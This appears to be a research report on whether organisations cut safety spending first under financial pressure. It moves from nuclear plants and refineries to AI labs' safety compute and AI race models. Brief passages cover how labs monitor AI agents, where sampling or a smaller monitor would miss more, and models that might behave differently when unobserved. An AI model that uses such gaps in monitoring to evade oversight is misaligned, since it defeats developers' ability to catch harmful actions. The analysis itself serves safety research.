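Limited liability might lead profit-seeking owners to neglect safety at a nuclear plant, as in Shavell's example of the electric utility. Researchers could test this idea in the United States after many states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s. Regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which were paid the market price for their power. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the rest.

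Hausman found no sign that safety had suffered at the plants with new owners, and some signs that it had improved. In a summary of the study, she reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less exposure of workers to radiation. The plants also had fewer initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that show something has gone wrong. The estimates are imprecise because these events are rare. But the plants were also running more, which would normally give more opportunities for something to go wrong. Hausman cites research by Davis and Wolfram, who found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points.

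The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined initiating events and corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. If Lei and Tsai are right, the sales had no clear effect on initiating events in either direction, which is still some evidence against a collapse in safety.

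The cost of an idle plant could explain an improvement in safety. Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its power for $40 per megawatt-hour. The owner loses $960,000 in sales each day the reactor is shut down and saves very little, since almost all of its costs continue. A regulated utility has less to lose because regulators set its prices to cover its costs. Hausman suspects that the new owners improved maintenance and management to avoid long shutdowns, which would explain how the plants could produce more electricity without becoming less safe.

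Strict inspection could explain why plants that changed hands did no worse than the others, but not why they would do better, because the same regulator oversees both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has at least two inspectors working at every plant site, according to its *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance*, so an owner who skipped repairs would have a hard time hiding it. If Lei and Tsai are right and there was no real improvement, inspection alone may explain the results.

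The two explanations also depend on each other. An unsafe plant can run profitably for years if nobody stops it, but poor safety becomes expensive straight away once a regulator can shut the plant down. Hausman says her explanation relies on a regulator with this power, and that her result might not hold if safety rules became weaker.

BP's Texas City refinery suggests that, without close inspection, the cost of idle equipment isn't enough to stop managers from cutting maintenance. The refinery was consistently among the worst in its industry for the share of time its equipment was available, so it was already losing production to breakdowns, yet managers kept cutting maintenance. Few OSHA inspectors had the training to examine a refinery in detail, and OSHA had carried out very few comprehensive inspections of this kind anywhere.

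The nuclear result is also a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the new owners had plenty of money. Their reactors were much cheaper to run than the coal and gas plants they competed with, and Hausman describes their operating profits as tremendous. The sales therefore tested whether owners who want profits neglect safety, not whether owners who lack money do. Hausman also warns that her findings may not apply to a plant close to shutting for good, because its owner might skip some repairs with few future profits to protect.

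## Is safety cut before other spending, or along with it?

To test whether firms cut safety spending first, or cut it by more than other spending, a study has to compare the two within the same firm. Very few studies do this, and records of injuries, deaths and pollution don't show what else a firm cut at the time.

There is a reasonable argument that firms would cut safety first. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* argues that investors can follow a firm's spending on research or machinery but find its safety spending hard to track, which makes safety an easy target for managers under pressure. The study can't test this because it has no data on safety budgets, only on injuries. Being hard to track may also protect safety, because a finance chief looking for savings works from a list of budget lines, and the hour a supervisor spends checking machine guards isn't on it.

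### What finance chiefs would cut

In the early 2000s, researchers asked 401 financial executives what their companies might do if the quarter's profit looked likely to fall short of its target. About 80% of those who answered said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. About 55% would delay a new project, even if it meant losing a little value. Far fewer would adjust the accounts, with 28% saying they would draw on reserves and 8% that they would change an accounting assumption. One executive explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't easily challenge an ordinary decision to spend less.

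Maintenance is the item in the survey question closest to safety, and finance chiefs also mentioned it in interviews, along with hiring, travel and new software. But the survey grouped maintenance with research and advertising in one answer, so we can't tell which would be cut first. Technology companies were the most willing to make such cuts, at 90% compared with 79% elsewhere.

The executives also considered a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. They put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet its profit forecast, but at 59% if the project would push profit 10 cents a share below the forecast. If profit was already 50 cents a share below the forecast, they put the chance at 52%.

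That last figure does not fit well with one explanation of Caskey and Ozel's finding that injuries were highest at companies that only just met forecasts. The explanation is that managers who are certain to miss have little to gain from cutting. If so, they should be more willing to invest, but the executives said they would be slightly less willing. Managers may treat safety differently from new projects, or companies that badly miss their forecasts may have fewer injuries for another reason, such as having less work to do.

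### Long-lived investments

Garicano and Steinwender (2016), in *Survive Another Day*, studied what firms did rather than what they said they would do. They used data on about 1,800 Spanish manufacturers a year from 2003 to 2010, including the collapse in bank lending after 2008. They reasoned, as in the machine guard example, that a firm that might close has less reason to pay for investments that are slow to return money.

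They compared different kinds of investment at the same firm in the same year. This removes anything that affects all of a firm's investments equally, which a fall in sales might do. They measured how long each kind lasts by dividing one by the fraction of its value that it loses in a year. Advertising loses about 60% of its value a year, which gives 1.7, and office furniture loses about 10%, which gives 10. For each extra unit on this scale, investment fell by a further 2% or so after the crisis. Firms therefore cut furniture by about 17 percentage points more than advertising:

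0.02 × (10 − 1.7) ≈ 0.17

In their model, the danger of running out of cash works like a tax on investments that take a long time to pay off. They calculate the size of that tax as

1 − e^(−0.17 × 2/3) ≈ 0.11

or 11% on the longest-lived investment compared with the shortest-lived. The 2/3 reflects an assumption about how quickly the returns shrink as a firm invests more.

The evidence that credit caused the shift is fairly good. The gap between kinds of investment did not exist before the crisis. It appeared at Spanish-owned firms but not at foreign-owned ones, which could often get money from their parent companies. It was also larger at firms that had relied more on short-term bank loans.

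The simple averages look quite different, though:

| Investment | Value lost per year | Change in average spending, 2003–07 to 2008–10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | 60% | −21% |
| Information technology | 30% | −38% |
| Research and development | 20% | −6% |
| Vehicles | 16% | +45% |
| Machinery | 12% | −29% |
| Furniture and office equipment | 10% | −10% |

Technology spending fell most, and furniture spending hardly fell. This is partly because firms with large budgets dominate these averages, which also mix the effects of lost credit with those of the recession. The government was also paying people to replace old vehicles. But the order of cuts depends on more than how long an investment lasts. Garicano and Steinwender themselves cite Campello and colleagues (2010), who found that firms cut technology and marketing by more than capital investment.

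Safety was not one of the six categories. A machine guard probably lasts about as long as the machine, so the Spanish estimate implies that a firm would cut guards by about 13 points more than advertising, but by no more than other machinery. Such equipment was a small part of safety spending in the Ontario survey. The largest part was supervision, and the argument doesn't apply to it because its benefits come almost at once.

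BP's Texas City refinery roughly fits this pattern, since its capital spending on safety fell about as steeply as its other capital spending. But the refinery also cut training and inspection staff, and an argument about long-lived equipment doesn't explain those cuts.

### Cybersecurity budgets

Cybersecurity offers a more direct comparison because many companies budget for it separately. Like safety spending, cybersecurity spending is meant to prevent harm that may never happen, and some of the victims of a failure are outside the company, such as customers whose data is stolen. But attackers actively look for weaknesses, which may make cybersecurity harder to neglect than safety.

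The research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search survey corporate security chiefs every year. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) draws on responses from 587 of them and includes results going back to 2020.

| Year | Average growth in security budget | Security as a share of IT spending | Security as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 16% | 9.9% | 0.49% |
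| 2022 | 17% | 9.9% | 0.48% |
| 2023 | 6% | 11.6% | 0.63% |
| 2024 | 8% | 11.9% | 0.69% |
| 2025 | 4% | 10.9% | 0.69% |

Companies don't seem to have cut security first in 2023, when inflation and higher interest rates made them more careful with money. Growth in security budgets slowed sharply that year, but security's share of information technology (IT) spending rose, so companies must have held back other technology spending even more. The share fell only in 2025, when IT spending picked up again because companies wanted to spend more on other technology. IANS attributes that recovery largely to AI and cloud computing.

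Security's share of IT spending may have fallen less in 2025 than the reported drop from 11.9% to 10.9%. Security budgets grew by 4%, so IT spending would have had to grow by about 14% to produce that drop. That seems high, and some of the change may come from different companies answering the survey. But a separate report, IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), shows the same pattern among 355 companies and other organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Their security budgets grew by 5% in 2025 but fell as a share of IT spending, because AI and other infrastructure took so much of the new money.

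Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that security budgets grew by an average of 5% in 2026, but median growth was zero. About 45% of security chiefs had flat budgets and 10% had cuts. A flat budget buys less each year as salaries and software prices rise, so the typical company's security spending probably fell in real terms. Among those whose budgets were cut, 78% said the whole company was cutting costs. This suggests that when security is cut, other spending usually is too, although the figure doesn't show whether security lost more than its share.

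Ownership and financial performance matter most for budget growth, according to the 2026 report quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*. Security budgets grew by an average of 14% at companies backed by venture capital and 10% at those owned by private equity, but by only 1% in government and at non-profit organisations.

Within security budgets, software seems to have gained more than staff. Staff fell from 39% of the average budget in 2025 to 37% in 2026, while software, including AI, rose from 29% to 35%. With average budget growth of 5%, spending on staff would have barely changed, while spending on software would have risen by about a quarter. Part of that rise may be due to a change in the survey, which counted AI as a separate category for the first time in 2026. But security chiefs had already said in 2025 that they could get money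 for tools more easily than for staff, and only 11% thought they had enough staff.

Other surveys had more positive results. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports a benchmark from RH-ISAC, a security group for retail and hospitality companies, in which security spending rose from 0.57% of revenue to 0.75% in 2025, while IT spending rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. Those figures would make security 19% of IT spending, but the same benchmark gives 5.8%, so the averages must come from different mixes of companies. The consultancy BCG, which sells advice on cybersecurity, found that over 80% of about 300 security leaders were raising their budgets into 2027.

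Plans of this kind tend to be optimistic. In the 2026 IANS survey, only 45% of security chiefs had received a bigger budget that year, but 64% expected one the next year. IANS has an interest too, since it sells research that security chiefs use to ask for more money. But its figures are more useful here because they compare security with other spending over several years.

### Layoffs at Twitter and Microsoft

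Technology companies laid off many people in 2022 and 2023, including some who worked on trust and safety or AI ethics. Trust-and-safety teams deal with abuse, fraud and illegal material on a company's services. AI ethics teams look for ways a company's algorithms could hurt people.

Twitter is the clearest case of a company under financial pressure, because Elon Musk's purchase in October 2022 left it with about $13 billion of debt. In the first round of layoffs, a week later, it cut trust and safety less than the rest of the company. Twitter laid off about half its staff overall, but Yoel Roth, who then ran trust and safety, said his group lost about 15%.

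Later rounds of layoffs went further. Twitter told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that its trust-and-safety workforce had fallen from 4,062 to 2,849 by May 2023, a drop of 30%. Musk said that total staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, a drop of roughly 80%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the trust-and-safety count includes contractors. The number of engineers working on trust and safety fell from 279 to 55, also about 80%. The AI ethics team lost nearly everyone in the first round.

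Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was cutting 10,000 jobs, or less than 5% of its workforce. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation had already moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI and said it was still expanding this kind of work. The company was highly profitable, so disbanding the team reflected its priorities rather than a shortage of resources.

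Neither case fits a simple rule that firms cut safety first. Twitter kept most of the people who handled abuse day to day and lost most of those who built safety tools or studied the harm its algorithms might do. Like the Spanish manufacturers, it made its deepest cuts to work whose benefits would take longest to appear. But its new owner had strong views about content moderation, which may also have influenced the cuts.

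### What protects safety spending

Close inspection has the best evidence. American nuclear plants stayed safe under profit-seeking owners while inspectors watched them daily, and polluting companies kept up their spending where enforcement was strict. Publicity may also help. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* cites Christensen and colleagues (2017), who studied a rule that made mine owners report their safety records to investors. Injuries fell, even though the records were already public. We would expect this if managers cut safety partly because investors can't see it.

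Unions can make cuts harder because they negotiate for safety measures and then check that the firm carries them out. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?* gives this explanation for Caskey and Ozel's finding on unions. The studies of tax increases and broken loan conditions also found weaker or less clear effects where unions were strong. Unionised industries differ from others in many ways, but the three studies had similar results even though they looked at different pressures. By contrast, injuries rose more after tax increases at firms that used temporary workers, whose training costs more relative to the time they stay.

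Liability and insurance do more to prevent common injuries than rare disasters, as Shavell's argument implies. An American firm's workers' compensation premiums depend partly on the number and severity of its past injuries, so a firm that cuts safety soon pays more. That may be why profit targets did less harm in states where this insurance costs more.

Customers protect safety when they can judge it and take their business elsewhere. Governments, for example, can require contractors to meet safety standards, and profit targets had less effect on injuries at companies with many government contracts. But even well-informed customers may react too late. Many advertisers left Twitter because they worried about what would appear next to their adverts, but they left only after the layoffs.

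A firm can also build safety into production. A speed limit for forklifts, for example, doesn't depend on a department that head office can close or that managers can shrink, as they could the training department at Texas City. But when safety is part of everyone's job, it can suffer when the work speeds up, as it did at hospitals where each doctor had to treat more patients.

A separate budget at least gives someone a figure to defend. In the 2026 security survey, about 70% of companies that tracked AI separately within their security budgets had increased its funding, compared with 42% of those that combined it with other security spending. Hinton notes that this doesn't show whether separate tracking led to the increases or the reverse. AI was also the most fashionable item in the budget, and a separate line for something less fashionable, such as fire drills, might be easier to cut. None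 of these studies directly compares firms that have separate safety teams with firms that build safety into production.

The evidence differs for each of the three things that "cut safety first" can mean:

| Meaning | Evidence for | Evidence against, or missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms spend less on safety | After China tightened its pollution rules, heavily polluting companies' safety funds fell by about a third relative to other companies'. Texas City cut safety investment by 78% over a decade. | The average security budget kept growing, though slowly. Most studies of other industries count injuries or accidents, not money. |
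| The safety share falls | In 1998–99, Texas City cut investment in safety and compliance by 45% and fixed costs by 23%. Security fell from 11.9% to 10.9% of IT spending in 2025, according to IANS. | Over the longer period, Texas City cut all investment slightly more than safety investment. Security's share of IT spending rose in 2023, when money was tighter. Twitter's first layoffs took 15% of trust and safety but half of the company. |
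| Firms cut safety before other items | About 80% of finance executives would cut discretionary spending, such as maintenance, to meet a profit target. | The same answer covered research and advertising. Most security chiefs with shrinking budgets blamed companywide cuts. None of these studies tracks the order in which firms cut safety and other items. |

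## What do AI labs spend on safety, and what does it compete with?

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety research between 13 and 20 July 2026. This is the most direct public figure for safety spending at a leading AI lab, though it covers only one company and one week. It comes from IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on measurements that Anthropic had just published.

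Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human help) and how labs divide their compute. Anthropic's figures are self-reported for now, but it plans to let independent evaluators check them.

Anthropic called the 6% conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute used by safety classifiers (models that screen for misuse). Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so its share of compute doesn't measure its share of effort. But a lab short of chips would have a commercial reason to keep any work that also improves capabilities, so the 6% may be a good measure of the research most likely to be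 cut.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed to go public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the main figures.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
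| Compute expense as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the 2026 compute bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. That split doesn't separate safety research from capabilities research, but the July figure allows a rough guess. If research and development took two thirds of the bill, or about $6 billion, then safety's 6% of that is about $360 million in six months, or 4% of all compute. This estimate assumes that one week in July was typical of the half-year before it, and it leaves out salaries, which could be a large part of the total. In the Ontario survey of employers, people's time made up most of safety spending.

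The guess is close to the 5% that Gan assumed for safety research, but Gan assumed that 45% of compute went to serving customers, a far larger share than at Anthropic.

Anthropic's legal form gives it some freedom to spend on safety even where this lowers profit. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty sets no minimum safety budget. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company played down to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic told them it would lose to its rivals unless AI took over the work of improving AI, which is a strong reason to favour capabilities spending.

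### Counting people and papers

Estimates of staff numbers are even rougher. In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. She compared the investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money spent on making models more powerful (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*).

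A headcount of safety staff depends heavily on who is included. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may also train it to follow instructions better. Headcounts also matter less as AI agents take over research. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A lab could now cut its safety research, or greatly expand it, without changing its headcount.

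The share of a lab's publications that deal with safety is easy to calculate but probably less informative. Labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it, but they are often willing to publish safety work. A count of papers can make a lab look much more devoted to safety than it is. It can also understate a lab's safety work. Anthropic posts many of its safety results on a separate website, which a count based on its main research page would miss. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of scientific work unrelated to its leading language models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its effort. Most counts also give a short blog post the same weight as a project that took a team a year.

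The research group Epoch AI estimates how much compute the labs use in total. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, and includes compute for research, training and inference (running finished models). Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the compute a lab uses differs from the compute it owns, since several labs mostly rent. Working out safety's share of these totals would require records of what each chip was used for.

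*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a lab could record how it uses its compute. The lab would log each job's chip-hours and who started it, sort the jobs by purpose, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them. In an invented example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for customers, 4% for misuse classifiers and 4% for research with little effect on capabilities. Another 2% serves customers in ways that also help to train new models, and 7% is idle.

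Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more able, even if it also makes them safer. This prevents a lab from relabelling ordinary training as safety, but it also counts some useful safety work as capabilities work. They argue that strict auditing could limit the error in a lab's disclosure to about 6%, even if the lab were trying to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example. An audit accurate enough to confirm that a lab has slowed its capabilities research might still miss the loss of half its safety research.

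### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, made the best-known promise to set aside compute for safety. In July 2023 it announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to this problem over the next four years.

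The pledge was for less than a fifth of OpenAI's future compute. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the pledge referred to the 2023 capacity, it came to 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. The wording also left it unclear whether the team would get the full amount every year or have it spread over four years, which would average a quarter as much each year.

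Even so, the team reportedly never received anything close to 20%. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike had resigned earlier that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI then closed the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

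The reported shortfall rests on anonymous sources, but Leike's statement supports it. A leadership dispute may also have contributed, since Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The safety team went short because other teams wanted the same chips, even though Microsoft had promised OpenAI billions of dollars at the start of 2023 and the company's compute was growing quickly. The case is therefore not an example of a firm cutting safety because it was running out of money.

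A lab can break such a promise without announcing a cut. Nobody outside OpenAI could see how many chips the team had, and the company had published no schedule to compare that number with. A promise of a set number of chip-hours each quarter, with an outside check, would have been harder to break.

### Short of chips, not cash

Anthropic has plenty of money in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It paid $5.6 billion for compute in the second quarter, and at that rate the money on hand would cover nearly six years of compute even with no revenue. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but most of that came from accounting changes in the value of financial instruments. EconoTimes puts the operating loss at $693 million.

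Chips are harder to get. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing called the market for compute "intensely competitive" and listed the company's dependence on compute among its main risks. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also need chips for their own AI products and could serve themselves first. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was out of GPUs, the chips most labs use, and would have to delay giving a new model to some of its paying customers.

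Despite the shortage, a lab with enough money can get more compute by outbidding other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading American labs together probably used less than half. But many of the remaining chips are already under contract, and new data centres take time to build, so a lab that pays today may wait a year or two for its chips. Epoch AI also expects the leading labs to take a much larger share within a few years, after which they could add compute only about as fast as factories produce chips.

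This weakens the comparison with firms hit by a credit shock. Those firms may give up investments that pay off slowly, like the machine guard, but Anthropic can easily afford them. Its safety teams instead compete for chips that could be used to earn money or train the next model.

The accounts give a rough idea of how much those chips could earn. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half. If less than a third of its compute bill for that period went to serving customers, that compute cost under $3 billion and brought in more than $5 of revenue per dollar on average. An extra dollar of compute would bring in less, and nothing if no customers were waiting for capacity. Still, the opportunity cost of giving chips to a safety team could be several times what the chips cost to rent.

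A better comparison is a metal mine during a boom, which has more cash for safety but also more reason to keep producing. Extra cash should help labs hire researchers, pay outside testers or improve security, but it can't quickly buy more compute. We therefore expect a lab in Anthropic's position to be generous with safety work that depends on people and less generous with work that depends on chips. The OpenAI case fits this, since the team reportedly complained about compute, not salaries.

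Safety teams also compete for staff, because many people who can do safety research could work on capabilities just as well. A rich lab can respond by paying more, but the people it hires often come from other labs.

Anthropic could still run short of cash later. Forlini puts its commitments for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash on hand. Adding deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX and data centre leases worth $125.2 billion would bring Forlini's range to about $800 billion, which may explain the gap. These commitments resemble debt, because Anthropic must pay whether or not its customers keep buying. If its revenue fell far below its plans, Anthropic would be much more like the indebted companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study, and would have more chips than it could comfortably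 pay for.

OpenAI's finances already look more fragile. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI needs investors to keep covering operating losses of about $21 billion a year, so a sudden loss of confidence would affect it much as a credit shock affects a factory. Google and Meta can fund their labs from advertising profits. Export controls limit Chinese labs' access to the best chips, however much money they have.

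### Taking chips from customers or from research

A lab can give safety research more compute by taking chips either from serving customers or from capabilities research. Taking them from customers reduces revenue now, while taking them from capabilities research delays the lab's next model, which may reduce revenue for longer.

Gan models the choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capabilities research, for a regulator who wants to make a catastrophe less likely but limits how much service customers lose. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each one arrives, but customers then wait longer for better models. When the research would greatly improve their services, customers lose less by giving up compute than by waiting for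 the research to finish.

In Gan's main scenario, taking compute from customers, most of it early, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from an assumed 75% under full-speed development to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well, under the best rule Gan tested, lowers it by at most one more percentage point. The size of the improvement depends on how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows.

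The result also concerns what a regulator should want, and a lab might choose differently. A lab would count every lost customer, and might find it easier to postpone a training run. It might also take the compute from safety research, since its finance department can't trace any revenue to safety researchers.

### Which safety work needs compute?

Safety work varies a great deal in how much compute it uses, so a shortage of chips would not affect all of it equally.

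| Safety work | What uses the compute | What increases the need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Running a finished model on questions and tasks | Longer tasks and more attempts |
| Alignment training | Further training on examples of good behaviour | Larger models and more rounds of training |
| Interpretability | Recording and analysing activity inside a model | Larger models and more detailed study |
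| Monitoring | Checking answers and actions with another model | More customers and more agents |
| Research by AI agents | Running the agents and their experiments | More agents, with no obvious upper limit |

The writer Scott Alexander estimates that the safety testing regulators require costs about a thousandth as much as a training run. At that rate, a lab that spends $1 billion on training would spend about $1 million on tests, so skipping them would save very little relative to its training budget.

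Waiting for the results of safety tests can cost a lab far more than running them. Anthropic earned about $890 million a week in the second quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise revenue by only 5%, each week that testing delayed its release would cost about $45 million in sales. A hurried lab would therefore be more likely to shorten the tests than to refuse to pay for them. A chip shortage could relieve some of this pressure, because a lab without the compute to serve a new model widely would lose less by waiting.

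Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, has also taken little compute at times. OpenAI reported in 2022 that training GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2% of the compute used to train the original model. Labs now use much more compute at this stage, though a lot of it goes to making models better at tasks such as programming. Alignment training also helps to sell the product. In the same research, people preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of a model more than 100 times its size without it. A lab short of compute would probably keep this kind of training, since it can improve a product more than making the model much larger. The lab would have less reason to keep training that customers don't notice, such as teaching a model not to deceive its developers.

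Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, can need much more compute. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of small neural networks that each break the activity in one part of a Gemma 2 model into pieces that people may be able to understand. Making them took about 15% of the compute that Google had used to train the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Doing the same for a leading model could be very expensive. Researchers can use less compute by studying a smaller model or only some of a model's layers, but then they may miss what they are looking for. Product launches don't usually depend on this work, so it is easy to postpone.

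The compute needed for monitoring grows with the number of customers and agents. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and found that its real-time system had blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People review about 50 of those. Hiring more reviewers would let people read more of the flagged transcripts, but only compute can check a billion decisions. If chips became scarce, a lab could use a smaller monitor that misses more, or check only a sample. Customers would not notice the change, except perhaps through faster answers.

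AI agents that do alignment research could use the most compute of all. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Human researchers have little use for extra chips once they have enough for their experiments, but a lab that uses agents can turn more compute into more attempts, so losing chips directly reduces its safety research.

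In Anthropic's July figures, safety took about 6% of all research and development compute but about 12% of the compute used for work done by AI. If that pattern lasts, safety research will need a larger share of a lab's compute as AI agents take over work from people, and its costs will depend more on the price of chips.

But more compute will not help equally with every safety problem. Researchers could already measure the ten failures in the study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, so the agents could try many methods and see which worked. Nobody knows how to measure, for example, whether a model would behave differently if it were sure no one was watching. A lab could run far more agents on such a problem and still not know whether any had succeeded.

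## What does the economic model of dearer compute predict?

The main economic model of compute prices predicts that more expensive compute makes AI labs safer only if safety gets much harder to achieve as AI models become more capable, and less safe otherwise. The economists who built the model don't estimate which case holds, and newer economic models that include time or the number of competitors sometimes give different results.

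### A race without prices

Models of AI races start from a common worry, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that a developer that delays a release for more testing could lose market share to less cautious competitors.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turns this worry into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then works safely with probability s. A team can therefore win by being more skilled or by taking more risk.

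Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. Capability could be anything from 0 to μ. Losing to a rival is e times as bad as a disaster, where e is at most 1. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

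s = μ/(e·n)

If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises to 67% if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. It is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because the leader then takes risks whenever its rival is close behind.

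In this model, the only downside of safety is a lower chance of winning. Nobody buys anything, so we can't use the model to predict what happens when chips become more expensive.

### Labs that buy their safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds a price for compute. (Mckay Jensen is not the Jensen who wrote about debt and wasteful managers.) In the paper's model, rival labs buy compute at a price r per unit. Each lab uses an amount Xp to improve its AI system's performance and an amount Xs to make the system safe.

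Performance is

p = B·Xp^β

where B measures how good the lab is at turning compute into performance. When Xp rises by 1%, performance rises by about β%. If β is 0.5, a lab needs four times as much compute to double its performance.

Safety is

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, A measures how good it is at safety work, and α plays the same role for safety as β does for performance. The last part of the formula is the safety tax: when performance rises by 1%, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about θ%. A high θ means that more capable models are much harder to make safe. If θ is negative, better performance and safety go together, as they might for self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

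The chance that a lab avoids causing a disaster is s/(1 + s), so odds of 9 to 1 mean a chance of 90%. In the basic version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins the race, so if two labs are each 90% safe, the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Jensen and colleagues also consider a version in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

A lab's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all labs. A lab whose model performs twice as well as its only rival's wins two times out of three. Each lab chooses Xs and Xp to make the following as large as possible:

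σ·q − (1 − σ)·d − r·(Xs + Xp)

Here σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster and q is the lab's chance of winning. The prize for winning is worth 1, and d is the lab's own loss if a disaster happens. The lab's payoff is its expected winnings minus its expected loss from a disaster and its compute bill. Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own.

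### When dearer compute makes labs safer

Suppose compute becomes more expensive and a lab buys less of it, but keeps dividing it in the same way. Putting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives

s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ)

If the lab multiplies both Xs and Xp by some number c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

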